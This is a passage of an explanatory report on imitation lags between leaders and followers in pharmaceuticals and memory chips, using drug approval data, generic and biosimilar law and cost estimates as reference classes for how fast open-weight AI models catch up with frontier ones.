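# Imitation lags in pharmaceuticals and semiconductors as reference classes for frontier AI

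## What an imitation lag is and how one sector can inform another

An imitation lag is the time between a leader first achieving something and a follower matching it. Drug regulators date every approval and chip makers release products in successive generations, so outsiders can often work out who came first, who came second and how far apart they were. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now follow one another too. A developer can spend six months testing a new model for dangers and expect to stay ahead if it thinks its rivals need two years to catch up, but not if it thinks they need three months.

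Three followers illustrate the range. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Tagamet, the first of a class of drugs that reduce stomach acid, in August 1977 and the second, Zantac, in June 1983, a lag of 5.8 years. These dates come from *The Economics of Follow-on Drug Research and Development* (DiMasi and Paquette, 2004), which covers 72 drug classes. Samsung, the South Korean electronics company, began in DRAM, the standard working memory chip of computers, with chips of a kind that American and Japanese companies already sold. On 20 April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters. It scores 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier,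 scores 153.5. Both scores have margins of error several points wide, so deciding whether Kimi K2.6 matched Gemini 3 Pro takes some judgement.

### Which two events, and at what cost

Measuring an imitation lag requires choosing one event for the leader and one for the follower. In *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, a review of research on pioneering firms, Lieberman and Montgomery (2012) ask whether a supposed first mover was first in the technology, in selling a product, or in developing a market. A chip maker, for instance, first produces a working sample, then ships to customers, and later reaches mass production. For the same history, the lag is short, perhaps negative, if measured from the leader's mass production to the follower's first sample, but long if measured from the leader's first sample to the follower's mass production.

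In AI, the choice between measuring from a model's announcement and measuring from its release can matter as much as the lag itself. OpenAI presented its model o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. That gap of just under four months is about as long as the average lag of open-weight models behind closed ones in early 2026, which Epoch AI put at four months. The lag also depends on the test used, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months on cybersecurity.

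A follower that is still behind has two lags. The backward-looking lag is the time since the leader first reached the follower's current level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures this lag by counting the months from when any proprietary model first reached a new open model's score to the open model's release. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. When Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.4 Pro, which scores 157.7, and nobody could yet measure how long an open-weight model would take to reach that score.

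The backward-looking and forward-looking lags are equal if both sides advance at the same steady pace. They differ if, for example, the leader gains ten points a year and the follower is five points behind and gains five a year. The leader passed the follower's present level six months ago, so the backward-looking lag is six months. The follower needs a year to reach the leader's present level, so the forward-looking lag is a year. If the two rates were swapped, the backward-looking lag would be a year and the forward-looking lag six months. A leader deciding how long it can wait needs the forward-looking lag, which always depends on a forecast.

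Imitation cost is what the follower spends to match the leader, and economists usually express it as a share of what the leader spent. The economist Edwin Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes the first empirical study of imitation cost, which he and his colleagues conducted. They asked firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries about 48 new products, and counted everything from applied research to pilot plants, equipment and the start of marketing. On average, imitation cost about 65% of the original outlay, but the share was below 40% or above 90% for about half of the products, and for one in seven the imitator had to spend at least as much as the innovator. Fourteen of the 48 products had no imitator yet, so their figures are the innovators' own estimates.

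Mansfield's group also measured "imitation time", which averaged 70% of the innovator's time and which a reader can easily mistake for a lag. It is the length of the follower's own project, from the start of research to the commercial introduction. The lag on the calendar depends on when that project began:

lag = (follower's start − leader's start) + follower's project time − leader's project time

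If the leader needs ten years to bring a product to market and the follower needs seven, a follower that starts four years after the leader launches one year after the leader does. A follower that works at the same speed but waits for the leader's launch before starting is seven years behind.

### Copying, another route, and races

During the lag, some followers copy the product, while others develop a different product that achieves the same result. A generic is a copy of an approved drug, and its maker has to show only that it is equivalent to the original. Zantac, a follow-on to Tagamet, was a different molecule in the same class, and such a molecule needs its own clinical trials. *R&D, Within and Between Patent Competition in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Magazzini, Pammolli and Riccaboni, 2013) distinguishes these two kinds of rivalry because generic makers wait for a patent to expire,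 while makers of similar drugs compete under their own patents.

Some firms that release a similar product later were working on the same problem all along. The FDA approved the antibiotic Biaxin on 31 October 1991 and Zithromax, a drug in the same class, on 1 November. One day is too short a gap for one drug to have been copied from the other. DiMasi and Paquette conclude that new drug development is better described as a race than as imitation after the event.

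Magazzini and colleagues model one reason why races can end so close together. Each drug candidate has *n* features to test, and each test takes time *L* on average. If two candidates share a fraction β of their features, the expected interval between the first arrival and the second is (1 − β)*nL*. Two candidates that share three quarters of their features therefore arrive, on average, a quarter as far apart as two that share none. The interval shrinks because the rivals drew on the same science, without either learning anything from the other's finished product.

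A three-year lag can result from copying, from taking another route or from a race. A copier may have had its version ready and waited three years for a patent to expire. A firm with a different molecule may have spent the three years on trials. Two racers may have run ten-year projects that began three years apart. These cases can't be told apart by the length of the lag, but they differ in what would have lengthened it. For example, stricter secrecy after the launch would have done little to delay the second racer, who never relied on the leader's product.

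### Forecasting from a reference class

Past lags can inform a forecast about AI only if AI resembles the cases they come from. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) set out the general method in *Intuitive Prediction*. They distinguished what a forecaster knows about the particular case from what is known about the outcomes of similar cases, which form the reference class. People rely heavily on what they know about the particular case, even when they know little, and neglect the reference class. Planners, for example, go through the steps of their own project and underestimate how long it will take, because some delay is likely even when each possible delay is unlikely. Kahneman and Tversky proposed an "external approach", in which planners ask how long such projects usually last. More generally, the forecaster finds the average and the spread for the reference class, makes an intuitive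 estimate for the case at hand, and then moves that estimate towards the class average, moving it further when such outcomes are less predictable. They suggested this procedure but had not tested it systematically.

The first step, choosing a reference class, is the hard one because any case belongs to many classes. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a forecaster predicting the sales of a new book could compare it with the author's other books, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general. A broad class supplies plenty of data, but the cases in it may have little to do with the book. Narrowing the class improves the fit but leaves few cases, and the new book may fall outside the range of anything seen before. The probability one gives to an event can therefore change with how one classifies it, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Hájek, in *The reference class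 problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem isn't limited to defining probability as a frequency, and that the other main interpretations each run into a version of it.

A frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability available at the time, could belong to several reference classes. It could be grouped with memory chips, because both require a lot of capital and new generations follow quickly, or with drugs, because the research is expensive and the finished product may be cheap to copy. The reference class could also include every new product with recorded dates.

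Kahneman and Tversky give the time a novel product will take to reach the market as an example of a quantity for which good reference classes are hard to find, because the instances look too different to compare. Development projects in different technologies may have little in common in absolute cost, but they suggest comparing the percentages by which the projects overran their budgets. Imitation lags can similarly be compared across sectors by dividing each lag by the usual time between product generations in its sector, which gives the lag in generations.

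In one hypothetical industry, a follower matches the leader's product after three years and a new generation appears every six years, so the lag is half a generation. In another, the follower takes nine months but a new generation appears every six months, so the lag is one and a half generations. The second follower is four times as fast in calendar time, but it matches a product the leader has already replaced, while the first matches one that is still the newest on the market.

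A lag measured in generations depends on what counts as a generation, which is unclear for AI. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months apart. If that interval is one generation, a four-month lag is about a seventh of a generation. But between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026, OpenAI released a new numbered version roughly every two months. If each of those versions is a generation, the same four-month lag is about two generations. The choice of definition can change the result of a comparison across sectors, so a lag in generations can supplement the lag in months but not replace it.

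### The baseline across industries

*First-mover advantage and the speed of competitive entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) provides the broadest reference class with usable dates. Agarwal and Gort measured the interval between commercial introduction and the first entry by later competitors for 46 major product innovations in the United States. The average interval fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for innovations of 1967 to 1986.

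Agarwal and Gort attribute most of the fall to easier transfer of knowledge and skills between firms, which reduced the first firm's cost advantage. Growing markets also contributed, since a larger market has room for a second seller. DiMasi and Paquette, summarizing the study in more detail, report that skilled workers changed employers more often, scientific and technical information spread faster, and foreign firms increased the number of potential entrants.

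The 3.4-year figure is only a rough starting estimate for AI. Forty-six products spread over a century leave only a handful for each period, and a few very slow cases can raise a mean considerably. The interval ends when a competitor enters the market, which may be before it matches the pioneer's quality, so the lag to parity could be longer. Lieberman and Montgomery also warn that historical data of this kind may begin with the first firm that succeeded and miss earlier pioneers that failed. The trend toward shorter lags seems more reliable than the figure itself, because they cite later research in which followers again entered faster in more recent product categories. The series ends in 1986, so a present-day lag well under 3.4 years would continue the trend and need not mean that AI is a special case.

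### Candidate causes of the delay

Information alone probably does not explain the rest of the lag. Lieberman and Montgomery note that information leaks through staff who change jobs, published research, reverse engineering and plant tours. They also cite Mansfield's 1985 finding that details of new products and processes tended to reach rivals within a year of introduction. If rivals know the details after a year but enter after three or four, something else is delaying them, although the two figures come from different samples. The delay could come from regulation and legal exclusivity, the need for capital, or tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing and cannot fully write down. Who catches up depends on the cause. A follower with ample capital should overcome a lack of funding, and one that hires experienced engineers should overcome a lack of know-how, but neither can do much about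 a patent or a compulsory trial.

Patents raise the cost of imitation far more in some industries than in others. The firms that Mansfield and colleagues surveyed estimated that patents raised it by a median of about 30% in prescription drugs and about 7% in electronics and machinery. Without a patent, a rival could often have worked out a new drug's composition quickly and cheaply and begun to make it. Even so, rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented innovations within four years. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper, because the innovator would have had to disclose what it was keeping secret.

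Capital is the obvious candidate explanation for the imitation lag in memory chips. According to Lieberman and Montgomery, Samsung needed a large allocation of outside resources to build up its technical abilities. It later pioneered successive DRAM generations, paying for each with the high profits it earned early in the previous one, when it had few competitors. Capital can therefore extend a leader's lead as well as help a follower catch up.

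The evidence for tacit knowledge in Mansfield's survey comes from the one product in seven that cost at least as much to imitate as to invent. The imitations were no better than the originals. In many of these cases, the innovator had more experience with related products and processes. Patents did not disclose that experience, and rivals had difficulty acquiring it, at least for a time.

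## Drug approval dates and the arrival of the second drug in a class

Researchers at the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development have repeatedly measured how long the first drug in a class remains the only one on the American market. They sort new drugs into classes and count the years from the FDA's approval of the first drug in each class to its approval of the second.

Tufts researchers DiMasi and Paquette put two drugs in the same class if doctors used them mainly for the same conditions and they had either a similar chemical structure or the same mode of action. They ignored new formulations of existing drugs and dropped the few classes in which one company sold every drug. Generics do not count as second drugs. The study covers classes whose first drug won approval between 1960 and 1998, with followers through 2003. They call the time before a rival arrives "marketing exclusivity",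 although it does not depend on any legal right.

They found 235 follow-on drugs in the 72 classes. Mevacor (lovastatin), the first of the cholesterol-lowering statins, was the only one on the market for 4.2 years, until Pravachol (pravastatin) arrived in October 1991. Levitra followed Viagra after 5.4 years, and the cancer drug Paraplatin followed Platinol after 10.2. The FDA approved the fertility hormones Gonal-F and Follistim on the same day in September 1997.

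The median lag fell from 10.2 years for classes that opened in the 1970s to 1.2 years for those that opened between 1995 and 1998. The mean fell from 8.2 years to 1.8. The 1970s figures come from only nine classes, including the one in which Tagamet led Zantac by 5.8 years, a short lag for that decade. DiMasi and Paquette excluded two other classes as outliers, with lags of 19.4 and 21.6 years. Including them raises both the mean and the median for the 1970s to 10.5 years.

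They also fitted a straight line to the classes from 1970 to 1998 and estimated that the lag shrank by 3.6 years per decade. The fit is loose, since the year of the first approval accounts for only 36% of the variation in the lag. The line reaches zero in about 2001, so the decline could not have continued at that pace for much longer.

DiMasi and Paquette suggest several reasons for the fall. Companies moved from screening compounds at random to designing them for known biological targets, so more of them worked from the same science at the same time. Companies also had more reason to launch early because a 1984 law eased generic entry and American health plans tightened cost control in the 1990s. The approval dates alone cannot show how much each change contributed.

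### The series after the 1990s

The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development (Tufts CSDD, 2009) put the median lag at 2.5 years for the early 2000s. A 2015 update covered 40 classes whose first drug was approved between 1998 and 2011. According to the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials, the median was 4.7 years for classes whose first drug was approved by 2004 and 2.3 years for later ones. The table combines these figures into one series. Its medians up to 1998 are calculated from the approval dates listed by DiMasi and Paquette, excluding their two outliers.

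| First drug in the class approved | Number of classes | Median years to the second drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 9 | 7.2 |
| 1970s | 9 | 10.2 |
| 1980–1984 | 5 | 7.2 |
| 1985–1989 | 14 | 4.1 |
| 1990–1994 | 15 | 3.0 |
| 1995–1998 | 18 | 1.2 |
| Early 2000s (2009 study) | not given | 2.5 |
| 1998–2004 (2015 study) | 40 together with the next row | 4.7 |
| 2005–2011 (2015 study) | see above | 2.3 |

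The steep fall ended in the 1990s, and the median lag has since fluctuated between about one and five years. Applied Clinical Trials correctly described the change from 4.7 years to 2.3 as a 51% reduction, but the lower figure is still almost twice that of the late 1990s. *Competitive Development in Pharmacologic Classes* (DiMasi and Chakravarthy, 2016) found a median of 2.7 years across 43 classes.

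The figures of 2.5 and 4.7 years seem to conflict, because both include classes that opened in the early 2000s. One likely reason for the difference is that the later study covered several more years of approvals, so it could count classes whose second drug was slow to arrive. The researchers may also have changed their list of classes. A Johnson & Johnson policy brief (2025) still gives 2.5 years as the time to competition for first-in-class drugs.

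### Missing classes and unfinished waits

The Tufts data include a class only once it has a second drug, so the calculation leaves out first-in-class drugs that never face a rival, which have the longest lags. Suppose that 40 classes have a second drug, which arrived after a median of 2.3 years, and another 40 have none. Half of all 80 classes would then have a second drug only once the slowest of the 40 arrived, perhaps after ten years or more.

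DiMasi and Paquette note that other drugs seldom follow the first in a class when it treats a rare disease, because the market is small. Only seven of their 72 classes began with such a drug. The scarcity of these drugs in the sample could matter more today. *Rising Levels of Innovation in Expedited Designations among FDA-Approved Drugs*, which covers 2012 to 2024, classifies about 40% of all approved drugs, and 62% of those for rare diseases, as first-in-class.

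Recent classes cause another problem, because the data end before some of their second drugs arrive. Suppose second drugs always arrive after one, three, five, seven or nine years, in equal numbers, so that the true median is five years. For classes that opened ten years before the data end, a researcher sees all five lags and gets the correct median. For classes that opened four years before the end, the researcher sees only the lags of one and three years and gets a median of two. The lag seems to have fallen by more than half, although the true median is still five years.

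DiMasi and Paquette argued that this hardly affected their results. They searched databases of drugs in clinical trials for potential rivals to the drugs from 1995 to 1998 that still had none, and found them for only five. If all five had eventually gained a rival, the median lag for those years would have risen only from 1.2 to 1.7 years. They could not find rivals that had yet to begin trials, but the fall in the lag up to the late 1990s looks real, at least among classes that attract a second drug.

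The figure for 2005 to 2011 is less reliable because the 2015 study counted only drugs on the market by 2014. A class that opened in 2011 could enter the data only if its second drug arrived within about three years. The cut-off may therefore explain part of the apparent drop from 4.7 years to 2.3. Similarly, the estimated median interval between the second and third follow-on drugs in classes from the 1990s rose from 0.9 years in the 2004 study to 1.3 years in the 2009 one.

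Some waits are too long for any of these studies to capture. *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval* mentions febuxostat, a gout drug that arrived nearly 50 years after allopurinol, the previous drug in its class. DiMasi and Paquette's list stops in 2003 and includes neither drug.

The lag also depends on how a class is defined. DiMasi and Paquette treat three generations of quinolone antibiotics as three classes, with lags of 11.3, 1.0 and 0.9 years. Had they counted all quinolones as one class, only the 11.3-year lag would remain. Cancer drugs are difficult to classify because one drug often treats several cancers. Olivier, Haslam and Prasad (2021), in *Anticancer Drugs Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration*, classified 332 approvals from 2009 to 2020. They counted 16% as having a new mechanism when they treated all cancers as one field, and 37% when they treated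 each tumour type separately. Pembrolizumab, for example, was the first antibody against the protein PD-1 approved for melanoma, in 2014, and the first approved for head and neck cancer, in 2016. The 2016 approval opens a new class only if each tumour type is treated separately.

Drug companies also help to fund the Tufts research. DiMasi and Faden (2011), in *Competitiveness in follow-on drug R&D*, disclose a grant from PhRMA, the American industry's trade association. Corporate grants partly fund the centre, and DiMasi has consulted for the industry and served as an expert witness in its litigation. The industry has a stake in the findings because critics accuse it of wasting money on "me-too" drugs that imitate successful ones. Anyone can check the 2004 list against public approval dates, but the followers' trial start dates are harder to check because they come partly from a survey and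 the centre's own databases.

### Trials that began before the first approval

DiMasi and Faden examined five decades of development and patent histories and, like DiMasi and Paquette, concluded that rival drugs in a class usually come from a development race. The main evidence is how far followers had progressed when the first drug was approved. DiMasi and Paquette found that in classes that opened in the 1960s, only 17% of followers had begun human trials by then. The share rose to 27% for classes from the 1970s, 67% for the late 1980s and 96% for the late 1990s. In the late-1990s classes, two thirds of followers had already begun phase III, the large trials that usually precede an application for approval.

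The 2015 update found much the same for recent classes. *Competition Quickly Follows First-In-Class Approvals* (Mezher, 2015) reported that in classes from 2005 to 2011, when the FDA approved the first drug, 90% of followers had reached phase I, the first tests in humans, and 57% had reached phase III. In 73% of those classes, at least one rival was already in phase III.

Trial lengths support the same conclusion without relying on Tufts data. *Timelines of translational science* examined drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2014. First-in-class drugs had spent an average of 9.8 years in clinical trials and follow-on drugs 8.9 years. A company that began trials on the day the leader's drug was approved would therefore finish about nine years later. To finish only 2.3 years later, it would have to begin more than six years before that approval, roughly three years after the leader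 began its own trials. This calculation is rough because the averages come from different samples, but it also fits the 1970s, when most followers had not begun trials by the first approval and the median lag was about ten years.

A median lag of two or three years thus mostly reflects how far apart the companies started and how quickly each developed its drug. It is a poor guide to how long a company would need to develop a rival drug if it waited for the leader to succeed. A better starting estimate is nine years of trials plus the time for earlier laboratory work.

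The 90% figure probably overstates how common racing is, because of the same 2014 cut-off that shortens the measured lag. A company that began trials after a first approval in 2008 would typically have won its own approval around 2017, too late to be counted. Mezher gives a share of 66% for all classes from 1998 to 2011, so the share for 1998 to 2004 must have been below 66%. Slow followers in those older classes had at least ten years to win approval before the study ended.

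Many latecomers clearly do join some classes that already have several drugs, though DiMasi and Paquette had doubted this. pharmaphorum's *Is the launch environment really more competitive now?* (2022) reports an analysis by the data company IQVIA of the best-selling classes in three periods. Sixteen years after the first launch, a class had an average of six drugs in the earliest group and 12 in the latest. Two thirds therefore seems a safer estimate than nine tenths for the share of all followers that started early. A second drug that arrives within two or three years of the first almost certainly started early, because trials take so long.

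A follower that started early may still have taken the idea from the leader, because companies file patents and publish results long before approval. Applied Clinical Trials' *Nearly All Later Entrants to Drug Classes Were in Clinical Testing* (2015) reports that every later drug had a patent filing somewhere before the first drug's American approval. The followers therefore did not wait for that approval, but the filings don't show whether they worked independently.

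According to the 2009 Tufts CSDD release, about half of the follow-on drugs had a patent filing earlier than any for the drug that eventually came first. Since the early 1990s, nearly one in three had also entered human trials before that drug. The companies behind these drugs had little to copy when they began, and some were ahead for a time. The other half may have learned from the leader's patents or reached the same idea later on their own.

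### Crowded classes and the GLP-1 drugs

The Tufts medians end with classes that opened in 2011. For later years, most figures come from consultancies and investors, who count different things. L.E.K. Consulting's *When Is It Too Late?* (2025) examined 189 later entrants that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2023 and found that 28 (15%) arrived within two years of the first drug in their class.

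That is slower than the Tufts median of 2.3 years, but L.E.K. included every later drug, while the Tufts median covers only the second. L.E.K. also selected drugs by the follower's approval date, so its sample can include a drug that arrived 15 years after the leader, which a study of recently opened classes would miss. However, a class with ten followers is counted ten times.

Many more rivals are now in development than will reach the market. L.E.K. Consulting's *Is biopharma doing enough to advance novel targets* (2026) reports that companies had about 10,000 drugs with a known biological target in laboratory or clinical development at the end of 2024. Thirty-seven targets, about 2% of all targets, had 50 or more drugs each and accounted for roughly a quarter of the pipeline. *Biotech Wisdom Of The Crowds* (2025), a post on the investor blog LifeSciVC, counts more than 300 cancer programmes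 aimed at PD-1 or its partner protein, and more than 200 obesity programmes based on GLP-1.

Zhang, Osipenko and Hickman, in *Human and financial consequences of herding in oncology drug development*, use "herding" to describe five or more companies pursuing the same target. If all their candidates fail, the class never appears in approval data, which therefore cover only classes with at least one approved drug.

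The GLP-1 drugs, which mimic a gut hormone that lowers blood sugar and appetite, show how much the lag depends on which approvals are compared. The FDA approved the first, Byetta, for diabetes in April 2005 and a rival, Victoza, in January 2010, a lag of 4.7 years. For obesity, Novo Nordisk won the first approval with Saxenda in December 2014, then another with the more effective Wegovy in June 2021. Eli Lilly won approval for Zepbound in November 2023, 8.9 years after Saxenda but 2.4 years after Wegovy.

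Lilly's Zepbound came 8.9 years after Novo Nordisk's first obesity drug of this kind but only 2.4 years after Wegovy, the product it had to compete with. Lilly was already selling Zepbound's active substance, tirzepatide, as the diabetes drug Mounjaro, which IQVIA's *U.S. Launch Landscape Tracker* (2023) ranks as the best-selling American launch of 2022. Because tirzepatide also acts on the receptor for another hormone, a strict classification could put it in a new class, where it would be the first drug and have no lag.

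An IQVIA analysis reported by pharmaphorum suggests that entry has become faster in the largest markets. The classes that dominated sales from 1997 to 2005 gained new drugs at a rate of one every three years, compared with almost one a year for the classes that dominated from 2015 to 2021. IQVIA chose the five classes in each period for their high sales, which attract rivals, so these rates may not hold for classes with lower sales.

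### What being first is worth

The first drug in a class gains a modest advantage in market share. McKinsey's *Pharma's first-to-market advantage* covers 492 launches in 131 classes between 1986 and 2012. It compares each drug's share of class sales, ten years after the first launch, with an equal split among the drugs in the class. On average, the first drug's share was six percentage points above an equal split, which in a class of three would mean about 39% of sales instead of 33%. The first drug led the market in fewer than half of the classes.

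McKinsey found that the first drug in a class had a fairly sizable advantage if its lead was three years or more, and none if its lead was a year or less. By that measure, the first drug in many classes of the late 1990s gained nothing from being first.

A rule of thumb in L.E.K. Consulting's *First vs. Best in Class* is somewhat more favorable to the first drug. It gives the first of two drugs 58% of the market and the first of three 43%, eight to ten percentage points more than an equal split.

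Followers also seem to benefit from speed. In L.E.K. Consulting's sample of 189 later entrants, those that arrived within two years of the first drug averaged about $1.12 billion in US sales in their fifth year, compared with $380 million for the rest. Some of these sales are forecasts, and the faster group has only 28 drugs. The gap also doesn't isolate the effect of speed, since promising markets attract many companies early and their drugs would tend to have both short lags and high sales even if timing had no effect.

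McKinsey's estimate has similar weaknesses. It leaves out drugs with sales of $100 million a year or less, and therefore many first and later drugs that failed commercially. Company size may also matter more than order of arrival. First drugs from large companies had an advantage of more than ten percentage points, while those from other companies took less than an equal share of the market. Both consultancies advise drug companies on such decisions, and neither article gives enough data for an outsider to repeat its analysis.

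Some follow-on drugs overtake the first in their class because they are better. About a third of the follow-on drugs in the classes that DiMasi and Paquette studied received a priority rating from the FDA, which it gives to drugs that seem to improve on existing treatments. Lipitor was the fifth statin, yet two years after its launch it had 41% of the world statin market. In one form of lung cancer, the later drug Alecensa reduced the risk of progression or death by nearly half compared with Xalkori, the first drug in its class. But the FDA does not require a new drug to equal the first in its class, so a second drug can be approved before any follower has matched the first drug's medical benefit.

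## Generic and biosimilar entry as copying timed by law

The maker of a generic can skip the long trials that a follow-on drug needs, so copying takes little time or money. Yet in the United States the first generic usually arrives 12 to 15 years after the original. The time from a brand-name drug's launch to its first generic or biosimilar is the drug's effective market life. It mostly reflects when the law allows a copy, so it is a poor measure of how long copying takes.

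### How a generic reaches the American market

Before 1984, a company that wanted to sell a copy of an approved drug generally had to show in clinical trials that the copy was safe and effective. The results of these trials were fairly predictable, but the company could not charge enough for the copy to recover their cost. *Starving (or Fattening) the Golden Goose?* (Branstetter, Chatterjee and Higgins, 2014) cites an estimate that more than 150 drugs without patent protection had no generic version.

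The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 removed this obstacle. *The Role of Patents and Regulatory Exclusivities in Drug Pricing* (Hickey and Ward, 2024), a report for the US Congress, explains that a generic maker files an abbreviated application, which relies on the FDA's earlier finding that the original is safe and effective. The maker must show that its product has the same active ingredient, strength, dosage form and route of administration, and that it is bioequivalent, meaning that the ingredient reaches the part of the body where it acts at about the same rate and to the same extent. Companies usually test bioequivalence by giving both versions to a small group of volunteers and measuring the drug in their blood.

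In return, the act gave originators longer patents and a period of data exclusivity. According to Branstetter and colleagues, the patent extension makes up for part of the time lost before approval. It adds at most five years and cannot leave more than 14 years of patent life after approval. Data exclusivity lasts five years for a drug with a new active ingredient, and during that time generic makers cannot rely on the originator's trials. A rival could still apply if it ran its own full trials and no patent blocked it. A new use that required new trials gets three years of exclusivity, and a rare-disease drug gets seven years of a stricter kind.

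Patents usually last longer than data exclusivity. The originator lists its patents in an FDA publication called the Orange Book, and a generic maker can wait for them to expire or challenge them. To challenge a patent, it certifies in its application to the FDA that the patent is invalid or that its product does not infringe it. It can file this application four years after the original drug's approval, a year before data exclusivity ends. If the originator sues within 45 days of receiving notice of the challenge, the FDA generally cannot approve the generic for 30 months, unless the generic maker wins in court sooner.

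Challenging a patent in court is expensive, and a win also helps other generic makers who did not pay for the case. The Hatch-Waxman Act therefore rewards the first successful challenger by barring the FDA from approving another generic of the same drug for 180 days after the challenger starts selling its own.

Suppose the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient in January 2020. A generic maker can first challenge its patents in January 2024. If the originator sues over a challenge filed that early, the law extends the stay on the generic's approval until July 2027, seven and a half years after the original's approval. If the challenger then wins and launches at once, other generics can follow in early 2028. If nobody defeats the patents, the first generic may have to wait until the 2030s. Branstetter and colleagues report that more than 40% of generic applications included a patent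 challenge by the end of the 2000s.

### The route for biologics

Biologics are drugs made from living sources, and most are large, complex molecules. Even batches of the same product differ slightly, so a rival cannot make an identical copy. Congress created an abbreviated approval route for close copies, called biosimilars, only in 2010. A biosimilar must be highly similar to the original, with no clinically meaningful difference in safety, purity or potency.

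The FDA cannot accept a biosimilar application until four years after it licensed the original, and cannot approve one until 12 years after. The two companies exchange information about the relevant patents and then litigate, without the automatic 30-month stay that applies to generics. Pharmacists can routinely substitute generics, but they can replace the original with a biosimilar on their own authority only if the FDA has designated the biosimilar as interchangeable.

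### How long originals go without a copy

Rome, Lee and Kesselheim (2020), in *Market Exclusivity Length for Drugs with New Generic or Biosimilar Competition, 2012-2018*, used insurance claims to measure effective market life. They covered 264 small-molecule drugs and four biologics that first faced generic or biosimilar competition between 2012 and 2018. The median was 14.4 years for new small-molecule drugs and 21.5 years for biologics. Because the sample included only four biologics, replacing one could change their median by years.

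The small-molecule figure is more reliable, but it does not describe the whole sample. The Center for Biosimilars, a trade publication, reports that 159 of the 268 products were modified versions of existing drugs, such as new formulations. Their median was only 9.9 years. Sales mattered less than one might expect, with a median of 14.2 years for drugs with annual revenue of at least $500 million and 16.6 years for those below $75 million.

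Other studies put the figure for small molecules slightly lower. *One product, many patents* (Gupta, 2023) found a mean of 13.1 years for drugs with new active ingredients approved between 1985 and 2010. *Differential Legal Protections for Biologics vs Small-Molecule Drugs in the US* (Wouters et al., 2024) gives medians of 12.6 years for small molecules and 20.3 years for biologics.

Drake and Conti found no such gap in a newer comparison, published in the *Journal of Health Politics, Policy and Law*, of 141 small molecules and 15 biologics that first faced generic or biosimilar competition between 2015 and 2025. Effective market life was similar for the two groups, even though the biologics' patents were due to last much longer after launch.

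The disagreement probably arises because the first biologics to face biosimilars were old. The FDA approved Neupogen, which helps cancer patients make white blood cells, in 1991, and its first biosimilar arrived in 2015. For 19 of those 24 years, no abbreviated approval route existed. As younger biologics enter the data, this part of the wait disappears.

However, the newer sample may also understate the wait because, as in the Tufts studies, the data end before the slowest copies arrive. Most biologics do not appear in the sample. Monge and Thai (2025), in *Competition in the U.S. Therapeutic Biologics Market*, a US health department brief, count 62 biologics that have lost patent protection, only 12 of which have a biosimilar on the market.

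### What a copy costs

Monge and Thai estimate that a generic costs $2 million to $10 million and takes two to three years to develop, while a biosimilar costs $100 million to $300 million and takes seven to nine years. For new drugs, Wouters and colleagues estimate a median cost of $2.1 billion and a median development time of 12.7 years for a small molecule, and $3.0 billion and 12.6 years for a biologic. The table shows the copier's costs and times as fractions of the originator's.

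| | Generic and new small molecule | Biosimilar and new biologic |
|---|---|---|
| Copier's cost | $2–10 million | $100–300 million |
| Originator's cost | $2.1 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Imitation cost as a share | 0.1–0.5% | 3–10% |
| Copier's development time | 2–3 years | 7–9 years |
| Originator's development time | 12.7 years | 12.6 years |
| Copier's time as a share | 16–24% | 56–71% |

Developing a biosimilar takes close to 70% of the time spent developing the original drug, which is Mansfield's average for imitations, but its share of the original's cost is far below his average of 65%. Generics are far below both averages.

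The cost ratios probably exaggerate the difference. Estimates for new drugs usually include the cost of failed candidates and the return that investors could have earned elsewhere, while the generic figures probably cover little more than one successful copy. Even if these additions inflated the originator's cost tenfold, a generic would still cost only about 1% to 5% as much to develop.

Copying a drug costs little partly because the law lets generic makers rely on the originator's trials instead of repeating them, which saves them most of the money. Before 1984 they often had to repeat the trials, and copying the same pill cost far more, although the chemistry was no harder.

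A company that began work on a generic the day the original was approved could be ready to apply in two to three years. But the typical small-molecule drug has no generic for about 13 years, and development time cannot explain roughly ten of them. A biosimilar maker that started the day its original was approved would need seven to nine years, still less than the 12-year exclusivity. In practice, copiers have little reason to start that early.

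### Finished copies that wait for a date

Gupta found that 20% of drugs faced their first generic just as their initial protection expired, and another 8% just as a later patent or exclusivity expired. Launches would have no reason to coincide with these expiries if technical difficulty determined their timing. For the remaining drugs, the first generic came between two expiry dates or after the last one. Court victories and settlements could explain many of those launches, but so could slow approvals or weak demand.

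Gupta also tested whether extra patents delay generic entry. Companies often add secondary patents, on features such as a drug's formulation or a particular use, to the primary patent on the molecule. They patent their most valuable drugs most heavily, and generic makers are also keenest to copy those, so simply comparing drugs with many and few patents would be misleading. Gupta therefore used differences between patent examiners, some of whom grant far more applications than others. If the examiner affects generic entry only through the decision on the patent, the patent's effect can be estimated by comparing entry for drugs with lenient and strict examiners.

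On this estimate, one additional secondary patent delays the first generic by 10.6 months. The average drug in this part of the study had 3.4 such patents before generics entered, which gives a total delay of about three years if each patent adds the same amount. That assumption makes the total less certain than the estimate for one patent. The HIV drug Kaletra had 28 listed patents. Its primary patent expired in May 2014, and its first generic arrived in December 2016, after several secondary patents had also expired.

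Many generic makers wait to start selling after the FDA approves their product. Eglovitch (2025), in *Study: FDA finds competitive generic therapies launch faster than other generics*, cites an FDA analysis of 387 companies that had challenged patents. Only half began selling within six months of approval. The other half had a product that the FDA considered equivalent to the original, though some may have delayed for commercial or manufacturing reasons.

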